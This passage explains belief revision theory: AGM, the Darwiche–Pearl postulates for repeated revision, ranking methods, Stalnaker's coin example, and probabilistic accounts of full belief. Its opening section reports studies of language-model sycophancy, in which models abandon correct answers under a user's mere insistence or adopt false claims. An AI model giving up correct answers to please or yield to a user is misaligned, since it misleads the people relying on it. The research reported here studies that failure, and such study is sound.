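Language models often accept claims that they should refuse, which researchers call sycophancy. In its factual form, a model gives up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one or merely insists. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, asking "Are you sure?" made chat models drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. It also points out that these figures don't separate how strongly the user influences the model from how firmly the model held its answer. In belief revision, the corresponding distinction is between an input's credibility and a belief's entrenchment.

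Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 replayed conversations. In each, a model had answered a question, the user pushed back with one line, and the model answered again. A control replay left out the user's line. Most of the main results come from 240 short moral stories, so these results measure how often models changed their verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right.

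Some of the lines asserted the opposite verdict, and others only disputed the model's. Asserting the opposite resembles an instruction to revise, and disputing resembles an instruction to contract, although the model could not suspend judgment because it had to end with one of two verdicts. The models most affected by one kind were not generally those most affected by the other. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, compared with more than 0.8 between different wordings of the same kind. A fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

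The effect of the contrary opinion was also about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than on stories where it always gave the same verdict. But the opinion still affected stories with consistent verdicts, which accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models it affected most.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that telling smaller open models "I think that's wrong" could make them abandon correct answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones. The models usually switched to a particular answer only when the user supplied it.

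A model that never changed its answer would resist empty pressure, but it would also refuse good corrections. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON Bench, a sycophancy test, for scoring resistance to valid reasons the same way as resistance to empty pressure.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions and attributed the same claim to different sources. When the claim was false, the models adopted it more often from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that the models were treating the user's claim as evidence, not just trying to please.

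In a further comparison, the claim was correct for half of the questions and wrong for the other half. The table shows how often two of the models adopted it:

| Model | From the user | From a source described as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most claims from reliable sources. Sonnet 5 comes close to satisfying the success postulate, which requires accepting all new information. Neither model distinguished very sharply between the two kinds of source. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made the models less likely to accept claims from reliable sources.

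Sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections seem to depend partly on the same weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues used only examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 weights, then set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact.

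Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct. They do not specify how much weight to give a user's confidence or claimed expertise, which they argue depends on the system's intended role and the stakes.

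## Revising beliefs again and again

The agent that finds its door unlocked may learn a minute later that the alarm is off. If this second input is compatible with what the agent believes after the first, AGM requires its final beliefs to be the same as if it had learned both things at once. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) note in *When is an example a counterexample?* that the postulates do not constrain how the two revisions are related if the second input contradicts what the agent believes after the first.

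### What a belief set leaves out

Suppose Ann believes only that the door is locked or the alarm is on, and Ben believes only that the door is locked or the alarm is off. Both then hear that the door is locked (p). This is compatible with their beliefs, so each adds it. Because p implies what they believed before, both now have the belief set Cn({p}). Then both learn that the door is unlocked. Ann should presumably return to her earlier belief and conclude that the alarm is on, and Ben should conclude that it is off. But a rule that takes only a belief set and an input has to give them the same result, since their belief sets are now identical.

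A plausibility order can represent the difference between them. Among the worlds with an unlocked door, Ann ranks the one where the alarm is on as more plausible, and Ben the one where it is off. Both keep their ranking when they hear that the door is locked. Rott (2007), in *Two-Dimensional Belief Change*, therefore distinguishes the belief set from the belief state, a richer structure that determines how the agent's beliefs respond to any sequence of inputs. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision* that AGM uses a ranking to produce a new belief set but does not produce a new ranking, so the agent has none to use for the next input.

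One could accept that Ann and Ben must agree. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2014), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, call a method memory-free if the new belief set depends only on the old one and the input, and they observe that most standard methods are not memory-free. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann proposed a memory-free rule in 1994. Under their rule, when an input contradicts the agent's beliefs, the new belief set depends on the input alone, so having believed something before is no reason to keep believing it. According to Friedman and Halpern, Freund and Lehmann admitted that this is severe.

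### Why the policy cannot be one more belief

Perhaps the missing information could go into the belief set itself. Alongside "the door is locked", the agent would have conditional beliefs such as "if the door is unlocked, the alarm is on". With ⇒ for this kind of "if", the Ramsey test becomes:

(a ⇒ b) ∈ K if and only if b ∈ K\*a

K would then contain the agent's whole policy for its next revision. But Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a set of plausible postulates for revision.

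The argument begins with two belief sets, K and K′, where K′ contains everything in K. If b is in K\*a, then by the test a ⇒ b is in K. It is therefore also in K′, so by the test b is in K′\*a. This means that if one agent believes everything another does, that must still be true after both revise their beliefs by a.

Three agents, Ann, Ben and Cara, start with the same beliefs and no view about the lock or the alarm. Ann learns that the door is locked, Ben learns that the alarm is on, and Cara learns both. By Vacuity, each just adds what they learn to their initial beliefs, so Cara believes everything that Ann or Ben believes. All three then learn that the door is unlocked or the alarm is off.

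- Ann had no view about the alarm, so the news is compatible with her beliefs. She still believes that the door is locked.
- Ben had no view about the lock. He still believes that the alarm is on, and concludes that the door is unlocked.
- Cara must believe everything that Ann and Ben now believe, so she believes that the door is both locked and unlocked. But the news was consistent, so by the Consistency postulate her beliefs should be consistent too.

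The trouble comes from conditional beliefs. Ann, for example, believes that if the door is unlocked or the alarm is off, then the door is locked. She believes this only because she has no view about the alarm, and she should drop it when she learns that the alarm is on. Under Vacuity she must keep it, because the rule applies to conditionals as it does to any other belief.

Contraction has a similar problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hotel guest stops believing that the man in the next room is deaf. The guest now has reason to believe that practising the trumpet at night would keep the man awake. If that conditional belongs in the belief set, giving up a belief has added one, which the Inclusion postulate forbids.

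Rott once proposed rejecting the Ramsey test. Levi accepted it as a test of when an agent should accept a conditional, but denied that such conditionals belong in the belief set. Work on repeated revision mostly fits Levi's solution, since the ranking determines the agent's conditional beliefs without itself being one of the agent's beliefs. *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (Rott 1999) describes another puzzle that this raises. If the revision function is part of the agent's state, it has to operate on a state that includes itself. Rott avoids this circularity by representing a belief state as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and returns a belief set.

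### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

If a belief state is a ranking, a theory of repeated revision has to specify how each input changes the ranking. *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) showed that AGM is too weak to preserve conditional beliefs rationally. Suppose an agent believes the door is locked, has no view about the weather, and would conclude that the alarm is on if it learned that it is raining and the door is unlocked. If it first learns only that it is raining, AGM lets it rearrange its ranking so that learning the same sentence would now lead it to conclude that the alarm is off, even though nothing about the rain justifies the change.

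Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates. In this table, a is the first input and b the second. K\*b is what the agent would believe if it had received only b, and K\*a\*b is what it believes after receiving a and then b.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Condition on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If b implies a, then K\*a\*b = K\*b | Learning something and then something more specific has the same result as learning only the more specific thing. | Worlds where a is true keep their order among themselves. |
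| C2 | If b implies ¬a, then K\*a\*b = K\*b | If the second input contradicts the first, the result is the same as if the first had never arrived. | Worlds where a is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If a ∈ K\*b, then a ∈ K\*a\*b | If the agent would believe a on learning b alone, it also does so when it has learned a first. | If a world where a is true was more plausible than one where a is false, it still is. |
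| C4 | If ¬a ∉ K\*b, then ¬a ∉ K\*a\*b | If learning b alone would not make the agent reject a, it does not do so when the agent has learned a first. | If a world where a is true was at least as plausible as one where a is false, it still is. |

Much of the postulates' appeal comes from the conditions on the plausibility order. Learning a is no reason to change how plausible two worlds are relative to each other if they agree on a, and it should never make worlds where a is true less plausible relative to worlds where a is false.

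C2 gives the right result for Ann and Ben in the first example, where they learn that the door is locked and then that it is not. Each must end up with the beliefs they would have had after learning only that the door is unlocked, so Ann believes that the alarm is on and Ben believes that it is off. Freund and Lehmann pointed out that C2 is inconsistent with the basic AGM postulates if revision is a function of belief sets, and the example also shows why. Darwiche and Pearl removed the inconsistency by applying the postulates to belief states.

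### Four ways to change a ranking

The four postulates leave open how far the worlds that fit the input should move. These three methods need only an order:

- Conditioning deletes every world where the input is false and leaves the others in their old order.
- Natural revision moves only the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the front. All other worlds keep their order. Craig Boutilier proposed it as the smallest change to the ranking that makes the agent believe the input. Other names for it are minimal and conservative revision.
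- Lexicographic revision puts every world where the input is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. Rott calls it moderate revision.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn used numbers instead. His ranking function κ gives each world a rank that measures how surprising it would be to learn that it is the actual world, and at least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence a, written κ(a), is the lowest rank of any world where a is true. An agent believes a with firmness n > 0 if the lowest-ranked world where a is false has rank n.

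When the agent accepts a with firmness n, the new rank of a world w is:

- κ(w) − κ(a), if a is true in w
- κ(w) − κ(¬a) + n, if a is false in w

The rule shifts each of the two groups of worlds up or down as a block, so the distances within each group stay the same and the rule always satisfies C1 and C2. It can violate C3 and C4 if the agent already believed the input with a firmness greater than n, because the update then lowers that firmness to n. Darwiche and Pearl's own version leaves the ranking unchanged when the agent already believes the input and otherwise uses firmness 1.

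The methods come apart after two steps. Take the original ranking, with p for "the door is locked" and q for "the alarm is on": pq has rank 0, ¬pq 1, p¬q 2 and ¬p¬q 3. The agent learns first that the door is unlocked (¬p), and then that the alarm is off (¬q). The table lists the worlds from most to least plausible, with Spohn's ranks in brackets:

| Method | After ¬p | After ¬p, then ¬q | Final beliefs |
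|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q | unlocked, off |
| Natural | ¬pq, pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q | p¬q, ¬pq, pq, ¬p¬q | locked, off |
| Lexicographic | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q | ¬p¬q, p¬q, ¬pq, pq | unlocked, off |
| Spohn, firmness 1 | ¬pq (0), pq (1), ¬p¬q (2), p¬q (3) | ¬p¬q (0), p¬q and ¬pq (1), pq (2) | unlocked, off |

After the first input, all four agents believe that the door is unlocked and the alarm is on. After the second, the agent that uses natural revision believes that the door is locked again, although nobody has told it so. It initially believed that if the alarm was off, the door was probably locked. Finding the door unlocked moved only the world ¬pq, so the agent still ranks p¬q above ¬p¬q.

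This does not violate any of the four postulates. C3 and C4 would protect the belief that the door is unlocked only if the agent would originally have accepted it, or at least not rejected it, on learning that the alarm was off. Natural revision always satisfies all four postulates, but Darwiche and Pearl thought it had undesirable properties and gave an example of one. An observer sees a strange animal that looks like a bird, and believes that it is one. A closer look shows that it is red. An expert then says that it is a mammal. With natural revision, the observer stops believing that the animal is red, even though the expert said nothing about its colour.

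Natural revision accepts the newest information over everything else the agent believes, but then makes it the easiest belief to lose when the next surprise comes. Rott describes this as a lack of temporal coherence. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), by Booth and Meyer, proposes a method that changes the ranking almost as little as natural revision does. It also moves the most plausible worlds that fit the input to the front, but it breaks ties between the remaining worlds in favour of those where the input is true. If the observer had no view about the colours of birds or mammals, this is enough for them to keep believing that the animal is red. But the door example contains no ties, so the agent would again believe that the door is locked.

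Spohn's method avoids this result only because of the particular ranks used. The ranks 0, 5, 6 and 90 give the same result as 0, 1, 2 and 3 for a single AGM revision, but not for two in a row. With these ranks and firmness 1, the first input puts p¬q at 7 and ¬p¬q at 85, so when the agent then learns that the alarm is off, it concludes that the door is locked. To keep believing that the door is unlocked, the agent would have had to accept the first input with a firmness above 79.

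Rott objects that meaningful numbers are often hard to find, and would let the agent use another sentence to indicate how firmly to accept the input. In his "bounded revision", the agent moves the more plausible worlds where the input is true to the front, continuing as long as this reference sentence is also true in them, and then a little further. The result is natural revision if the reference sentence is a contradiction, and lexicographic revision if it is a logical truth. The agent no longer needs a number, but still has to know which sentence to compare the input with.

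### When the first report was false

Now suppose the door was locked all along. Someone gave the agent a false report, and a third person corrects it. The correction may come immediately, or only after the agent has learned, correctly, that the alarm is off.

| Method | Correction right after the false report | Correction after both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | No worlds left | No worlds left |
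| Natural | The original order | Already believes "locked, off", so nothing changes |
| Lexicographic | The original beliefs, but the order pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q | Believes "locked, off" |
| Spohn, firmness 1 | The original ranks | Believes "locked, off" |

Conditioning fails because it has deleted every world with a locked door. It works for an agent whose inputs are always true, but an agent that uses it cannot recover from even one false input. The other methods only move worlds down the ranking, so the agent can return to them.

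Natural revision does well here partly by luck. When the correction comes late, the agent has already discarded the false report, but it would have discarded a true one in the same way. With lexicographic revision and an immediate correction, the agent regains its old beliefs but is now surer of the lock than of the alarm, the reverse of before. If it then learns that one of the two beliefs is wrong, it will doubt the alarm. That seems reasonable if the person who corrected the report had good grounds, and less so if they merely repeated what the agent used to think.

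Spohn's rule restores the exact original ranks because the agent first believed with firmness 1 that the door was locked, and accepted the correction with the same firmness. Baltag and colleagues also study which methods lead to true beliefs in the long run.

### Stalnaker's coins and composers

Under C2, once a later input contradicts a false report, the agent's beliefs are the same as if the report had never come. This is a problem if only part of the report was false. For example, if the agent accepts a stranger's claim that the door is unlocked and there is a parcel on the step, and then finds the door locked, C2 requires it to stop believing there is a parcel as well.

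The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives an example with several independent sources in *Iterated Belief Revision* (2009), and Pacuit and colleagues retell it. Somebody flips two fair coins and puts each in its own box.

1. Alice reports that the first coin is heads, and Bert that the second is heads.
2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, report that the first coin is tails and the second is tails.
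3. Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that the first coin is heads.

Elmer says nothing about the second coin, so the agent should still trust Dora and believe that it is tails. But Elmer's report contradicts "both coins are tails", so by C2 the agent must have the beliefs it would have had if Elmer had spoken directly after Alice and Bert. It must therefore believe Bert that the second coin is heads, even though Dora has overruled him.

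Stalnaker objects that C2 makes the agent take back everything it learned in a step if a later input contradicts any of it. Chopra and colleagues, who defended the Recovery postulate, argue that Recovery captures the intuition behind C2. Both rules can bring back beliefs that have lost their support, so they are open to similar complaints.

Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example may be a misapplication of the theory. They assume that the agent starts with all four combinations equally plausible and revises lexicographically. After the second round of reports, it ranks "both heads" above "first heads, second tails", so it has in effect come to believe the coins are correlated. This would be fine if the agent had reason to think so, but people who hear the story assume the coins are independent.

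The result also depends on treating Carla's and Dora's reports as a single input. In a note, Stalnaker acknowledges this and says the theory places no constraint on what counts as a single input. If all five reports arrive one at a time, in the order given, lexicographic revision gives the right answer, that the first coin is heads and the second tails. So does Spohn's rule with firmness 1. Natural revision still gives the wrong answer, because Bert's report puts "both heads" above the correct combination and neither Carla's report nor Dora's changes the order of those two. The coin example is therefore a strong objection to C2 for inputs that contain several claims, but a much weaker one for agents that take in one claim at a time.

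Pacuit and colleagues' own solution is a probabilistic model in which each world specifies how each coin landed and what each witness said, with later witnesses more reliable than earlier ones. "Alice reports heads" and "Carla reports tails" can both be true, so the inputs no longer contradict one another and C2 does not apply. If the model uses AGM beliefs instead of probabilities, an agent that believes Alice will stop believing her after Carla reports tails only if it already expected Carla to report heads too. Otherwise Carla's report is compatible with its beliefs, and Vacuity makes it go on believing Alice.

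Stalnaker's counterexample to C1 has the same structure as an older puzzle about three composers, a version of which appears in Lin's survey, *Belief Revision Theory*. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. It then learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. It now thinks that they may both be Italian or both be French, and still believes that Satie is French. Next, it learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. Since all three might be Italian, it stops believing that Satie is French. This violates Vacuity, by which the agent should have kept its belief about Satie and concluded that all three are French, because the second piece of news was compatible with what it believed.

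C1 extends this demand to an agent that learns everything at once. Let a be the first piece of news and b the second.

1. If b is compatible with K\*a, then by Vacuity, learning "a and b" after a just adds b to the agent's beliefs.
2. By C1, learning a and then "a and b" has the same result as learning "a and b" alone.
3. So learning "a and b" alone has the same result as revising by a and then adding b.

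An agent that hears straight away that all three composers are compatriots must therefore also conclude that they are French. AGM's two supplementary postulates require step 3. Stalnaker infers that these postulates are really rules about repeated revision and are justified if and only if C1 is.

Whether the agent is right about Satie depends on how it compares being wrong only about Verdi with being wrong about both Bizet and Satie. If it finds the single mistake more plausible, it should conclude that all three are French, as AGM requires. If it cannot compare the two possibilities, it should leave both open. But AGM and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates both assume that the agent can compare any two worlds in plausibility, so the example is as much an objection to that assumption as to C1.

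In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis et al. (2019) show a further conflict, between Spohn's rule and Parikh's axiom, which protects beliefs on subjects that the input does not concern. The coin example shows how such a conflict can arise with C2. After the second round of reports, the agent's beliefs split into one about each coin. Parikh's axiom therefore requires the agent to keep its belief about the second coin when Elmer speaks, but C2 requires it to change that belief. Aravanis et al. also prove that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates allow more policies than an order of worlds can represent. They conclude that an order, like a belief set, is not enough to represent a belief state.

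### What is a state, and what is an input?

Friedman and Halpern think that researchers looking for better postulates should first say what an agent's state consists of and what it means for the agent to receive an input. Otherwise, in their view, nobody can judge whether a postulate is reasonable.

Their case includes the rule, which Rott had called "beyond controversy", that learning something the agent already believes changes nothing. This may be true of the belief set, but hearing a claim again can make the agent surer of it. With the original door ranking, an agent that learns that one of its two beliefs is wrong concludes that the door is unlocked. Now suppose that somebody first confirms that the door is locked. Lexicographic revision makes the agent surer of this, so when it learns that one belief is wrong, it concludes that the alarm is off. With natural revision, the confirmation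 has no effect. Which response is right depends on whether the person checked the door or only repeated what the agent had told them.

Order of arrival is another example. Konieczny observes that several papers on repeated revision do not distinguish between more recent inputs and more reliable ones. In Stalnaker's story the two coincide, since each witness is more reliable than the last. If Elmer had spoken first, lexicographic revision would have made the agent believe Carla over him. Konieczny describes a proposal by James Delgrande, Didier Dubois and Jérôme Lang that avoids this problem. They argue that if the world isn't changing, there is no reason to prefer the latest input, so the agent should weight each input by its reliability and combine them all. Repeated revision is then the special case in which each input outweighs those before it. The agent still needs some way to set the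 weights, but it could at least have evidence about how reliable each input is.

Friedman and Halpern describe two ways to specify what the theory is about. In one, an observation is evidence that the agent weighs against its existing beliefs and may reject, so the success postulate fails. In the other, the agent *knows* whatever it observes, and also has beliefs that go beyond its observations. Since knowledge is true, the agent can never observe something and later observe its negation. This rules out the contradictory inputs that caused most of the trouble with C2.

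The second way brings knowledge back into the theory, though only knowledge of observations. Stalnaker objects that Friedman and Halpern treat what an agent knows as something it can never revise, which he thinks distorts the questions that epistemologists ask about knowledge. Their approach also requires care in deciding what the agent has observed. They would say that an agent that reads the jammed indicator light has observed only that the light is green, not that the door is locked. When the agent finds the door unlocked, it can still know that the light is green and give up its belief that the light works.

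## Belief sets and degrees of belief

Bayesian theory, the best-known alternative to AGM, also describes an agent without using a concept of knowledge. It replaces the belief set with a probability function P, which gives every sentence a credence between 0 and 1. Logical truths get 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that one of them is true is the sum of their credences. An agent can satisfy these rules and still be nearly certain of things that are false.

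Suppose the agent at the door divides its credence like this:

| World | Door | Alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq | locked | on | 0.94 |
| ¬pq | unlocked | on | 0.02 |
| p¬q | locked | off | 0.02 |
| ¬p¬q | unlocked | off | 0.02 |

Its credence that the door is locked is 0.94 + 0.02 = 0.96, and its credence that the alarm is on is the same.

### Conditioning

When a Bayesian agent learns a, it changes its credence in every sentence x by a rule called conditioning:

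P′(x) = P(x & a) / P(a)

The right-hand side is the probability of x given a, written P(x | a). The agent discards the worlds where a is false and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to 1. If it finds the door unlocked, two worlds remain, and the probability of each rises from 0.02 to 0.5. The agent's credence that the alarm is on therefore falls from 0.96 to 0.5.

The formula divides by P(a), so an agent cannot condition on anything to which it gives probability 0. It also cannot take back what it has learned. After it learns a, P(a) is 1 and P(¬a) is 0, so it cannot condition on ¬a if a turns out to be false. Learning something else doesn't help, because if P(a) = 1, then P(a & b) = P(b) for every b, and P(a | b) is still 1. The agent therefore keeps gaining certainties and can never lose one, which Hansson (2023) calls the accumulation problem in *A Basis for AGM Revision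 in Bayesian Probability Revision*.

AGM revision is designed for the hard case that conditioning can't handle, in which new information contradicts the agent's beliefs. Let K be the set of sentences with probability 1. If a is compatible with K, then P(a) is above 0, and conditioning on a makes the agent certain of exactly the sentences in K+a, the expansion of K by a. If a contradicts K, then P(a) is 0 and conditioning on a is undefined.

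The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem by reserving probability 1 for logical truths. Under his rule, an experience changes the agent's credence in a to some number r, which can be less than 1, and the agent adjusts everything else to match:

P′(x) = r × P(x | a) + (1 − r) × P(x | ¬a)

For example, suppose the agent glimpses the door in the dark and becomes 70% confident that it is unlocked. Its credence that the alarm is on becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.979, or about 0.64. A better look can later move its credence in either direction. Conditioning is the special case where r = 1.

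An agent that follows Jeffrey strictly has only credences about the world and no full beliefs, so it has to keep track of every small chance of error. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* sets out a common explanation of why people also have full beliefs, which is that they let us ignore such chances. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a rule that derives beliefs from credences.

### A threshold for belief

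The simplest rule is the Lockean thesis, by which an agent believes a sentence if and only if its credence in that sentence is above some threshold less than 1. If the threshold is 0.95, the agent in the example believes that the door is locked and also believes that the alarm is on, because its credence in each is 0.96. But it does not believe the conjunction, because its credence in that is 0.94. Its beliefs are not closed under logic, so they do not form a belief set.

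A threshold of 0.93 would fix this example, but small risks add up. Someone who is 99% sure of each of twenty items in the kitchen should be only about 82% sure that all twenty are there, if the risks are independent.

One could restore closure by letting the agent believe everything that follows from its sufficiently probable sentences. This leads to the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with 21 tickets and one winner, each ticket's probability of losing is 20/21, or about 0.952. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent believes that each ticket will lose. It must then believe that no ticket will win, although it is certain that one will.

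Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up closure. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (1997), he concedes that this has odd results, but finds them less awkward in some cases than those of rival systems. *Ordinal and Probabilistic Representations of Acceptance* shows that keeping closure has a drawback too, because an agent's accepted beliefs must then fit rankings of states by how possible they are. This brings back something close to AGM's plausibility order.

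Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, found a further problem, which appears when the agent learns something. Suppose ticket 1 has a probability of 1/2 of winning, tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each, and the agent believes whatever follows from sentences with a probability of at least 3/4. It believes that tickets 2 and 3 will each lose, so it believes that ticket 1 will win. Then it learns that ticket 3 is out of the lottery. The probability of winning rises to 2/3 for ticket 1 and 1/3 for ticket 2. Neither "ticket 1 will win" nor "ticket 2 will lose" now reaches 3/4, so the agent stops believing that ticket 1 will win, even though that has become more probable.

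Setting a higher threshold for some sentences than for others can prevent this. But the agent may then not believe that ticket 2 will lose, even though it would believe so whether it learned that ticket 3 wins or that ticket 3 loses. Lin and Kelly report that, with three or more tickets, every combination of thresholds below 1 produces at least one of these two problems.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

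Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps both closure and a link to high probability. The agent's beliefs correspond to a set V of worlds, as in AGM, and each world in V must be more probable than all the worlds outside V combined.

This makes the beliefs stable. Each one stays more likely than not after the agent learns anything that is true in at least one world in V. Even if the new information rules out every world in V except the least probable one, and no world outside V, that one world still has more than half of the remaining probability.

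In the door example, V can contain just pq, since 0.94 is more than 0.06. The agent then believes that the door is locked, that the alarm is on, and that both are true. These beliefs also fit a Lockean threshold, but it must be chosen to suit the probabilities, such as 0.93 rather than 0.95.

"More than all the rest" can be a low standard. Suppose there are fifty worlds, one with probability 0.51 and the others with 0.01 each. Since 0.51 is more than the others' combined 0.49, the agent may fully believe that the first world is the actual one, although this belief is almost as likely to be wrong as right. The theory also lets a cautious agent withhold that belief. But the only other set of worlds that meets the condition is the set of all fifty, so the cautious agent can believe only logical truths.

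The result also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it considers only two, "locked" with probability 2/3 and "unlocked" with probability 1/3, it may believe the door is locked. If it then splits "locked" into "locked with the alarm on" and "locked with the alarm off", each with probability 1/3, neither is more probable than "unlocked". It may no longer believe the door is locked, although that still has probability 2/3. Leitgeb acknowledges that this dependence needs defending.

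Finer divisions tend to make the condition harder to meet. Rott argues in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. According to Douven and Rott, his calculations showed that a random probability distribution is much more likely to produce an informative belief set under Lin and Kelly's theory than under Leitgeb's.

### Comparing odds

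Lin and Kelly's rule starts with a question and a list of mutually exclusive answers. The agent rejects an answer if the most probable answer is more than, say, three times as probable as it, and believes that the truth is among the answers that remain. Conditioning does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers that both remain possible. In the lottery, ticket 1 is still twice as likely to win as ticket 2 after ticket 3 is ruled out, so the agent has no reason to change its mind about them.

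The agent can revise its beliefs without going back to its credences. It ranks one answer above another if the first is more than three times as probable as the second. When it learns something, it deletes the answers that the information excludes and believes that the truth is among the remaining answers that no other remaining answer outranks. It gets the same result as if it had first conditioned its credences on the information and then worked out its beliefs from them. Lin and Kelly call this agreement *tracking*.

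However, their revisions do not always obey AGM. In their example, an agent wants to know which of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford, and is sure that at most one does. Nogot has shown it some car keys. Suppose its credences are 0.6 for Nogot, 0.25 for Havit and 0.15 for nobody. Nogot is four times as probable as nobody but less than three times as probable as Havit, so the agent rejects only the possibility that nobody owns a Ford, and believes that one of its friends does. Then it learns that Nogot was only pretending to own one. Its credences become 0.625 for Havit and 0.375 for nobody, which are too close for it to reject either possibility, so it stops believing that one of its friends owns a Ford.

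AGM does not allow the agent to drop its belief. "Nogot does not own a Ford" is compatible with what the agent believed, so by Vacuity it should keep the belief and conclude that Havit owns one. Lin and Kelly think the agent is right to drop the belief, because its main reason for it was the evidence about Nogot. They add that if Havit does own a Ford, the original belief was true and justified but was not knowledge, as in Gettier's cases. The problem with the belief shows in how easily new information overturns it, which a belief set does not record.

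Lin and Kelly prove that the conflict is general. If a question has at least three answers, no sensible rule can both track conditioning and obey AGM. They call a rule sensible if an agent who follows it never believes a contradiction, sometimes accepts an answer without being certain of it, sometimes suspends judgment between answers, and does not drop an answer merely because its probability has risen at the expense of the others.

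Their rule can make an agent believe something that is probably false. If one answer has probability 0.44 and four others have 0.14 each, the first is more than three times as probable as any rival, so the agent believes it. If the question were whether the first answer is true, the agent would compare 0.44 with 0.56 and suspend judgment. Some philosophers accept such results. Jovićević (2024), in *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief*, describes recent work on the view that belief needs only weak evidence, depends on the question, and is sometimes a matter of guessing. Full belief in Levi's sense, by contrast, leaves no serious possibility of error.

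### Probabilities infinitely close to 1

Hansson keeps the strong notion of full belief but allows probabilities to include infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 and smaller than every positive real number. An agent fully believes a sentence if its probability is 1 or only infinitesimally less. Such beliefs are closed under logical consequence, because the sum of finitely many infinitesimal risks of error is also infinitesimal.

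To revise by a, the agent uses Jeffrey's rule with r = 1 − δ, where δ is infinitesimal. The worlds it rejects keep a tiny share of the probability, which serves as a memory of what it would believe if a were false. The original door ranking, with ranks from 0 to 3, shows how this works. Let ε be an infinitesimal, and let δ = ε:

| World | Rank | Probability at first | After learning that the door is unlocked |
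|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | almost 1 | about ε |
| ¬pq | 1 | ε | almost 1 |
| p¬q | 2 | ε² | about ε³ |
| ¬p¬q | 3 | ε³ | about ε² |

The agent first believes that the door is locked and the alarm is on. It then believes that the door is unlocked and still believes that the alarm is on, as it would under AGM with this ranking. If the door turns out to have been locked, the agent can revise again and recover its old beliefs, which ordinary conditioning would not allow. The exponents of ε in the last column are the ranks that Spohn's method gives for the same input with firmness 1.

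Hansson proves that, in a finite language where only contradictions have probability 0, the full beliefs of such agents change in exactly the ways that AGM allows, except that the agents ignore a contradictory input instead of accepting it. Repeated revisions satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, as Hansson shows in *Iterated AGM Revision Based on Probability Revision* (2023). He uses infinitesimal credences only because they have the right structure, and does not suggest that people have them.

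This is consistent with Lin and Kelly's theorem, which concerns beliefs held at ordinary probabilities below 1. In Hansson's model, an agent with a 15% credence that neither friend owns a Ford does not fully believe that one of them does, so it has no such belief to preserve. Lin and Kelly say that AGM's rules sound plausible for beliefs that are certain. Whether Vacuity is reasonable therefore depends largely on whether "belief" means treating a matter as settled or finding one answer much more likely than its rivals.

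### If a system outputs probabilities

An engineer might want to turn the outputs of a home security system into beliefs that a planner can reason with. The four approaches ask for different choices and offer different guarantees:

| Approach | What the engineer chooses | What the planner can rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockean threshold | A threshold | Each belief is highly probable taken alone | Combining beliefs may not be safe |
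| Leitgeb | The possibilities, and how cautious to be | It can combine beliefs, and compatible news leaves them more likely than not | Finer distinctions can leave it with few beliefs |
| Lin and Kelly | The question, its answers and the odds | It can revise without consulting the probabilities again | It may accept an answer that is probably false |
| Hansson | When to promote a sentence to full belief, and how firmly | It can use AGM revision and recover from mistakes | An output of 0.97 never becomes a belief by itself |

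For a single decision with known costs, the engineer should usually keep the probabilities. In the first example, there is a 6% chance that the door is unlocked or the alarm is off. Suppose this would cause an average loss of £2,000, which a guard could prevent for £50. The expected loss without the guard is £120, so the system should send the guard. A planner that instead relied on the belief "the door is locked and the alarm is on", which Leitgeb's rule allows, would not send the guard.

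All four approaches also take the probabilities as given. A threshold of 0.95 keeps errors below 5% only if the system's probabilities match how often it is right. Checking this requires comparing its outputs with the facts.

### Where the evidence gets its standing

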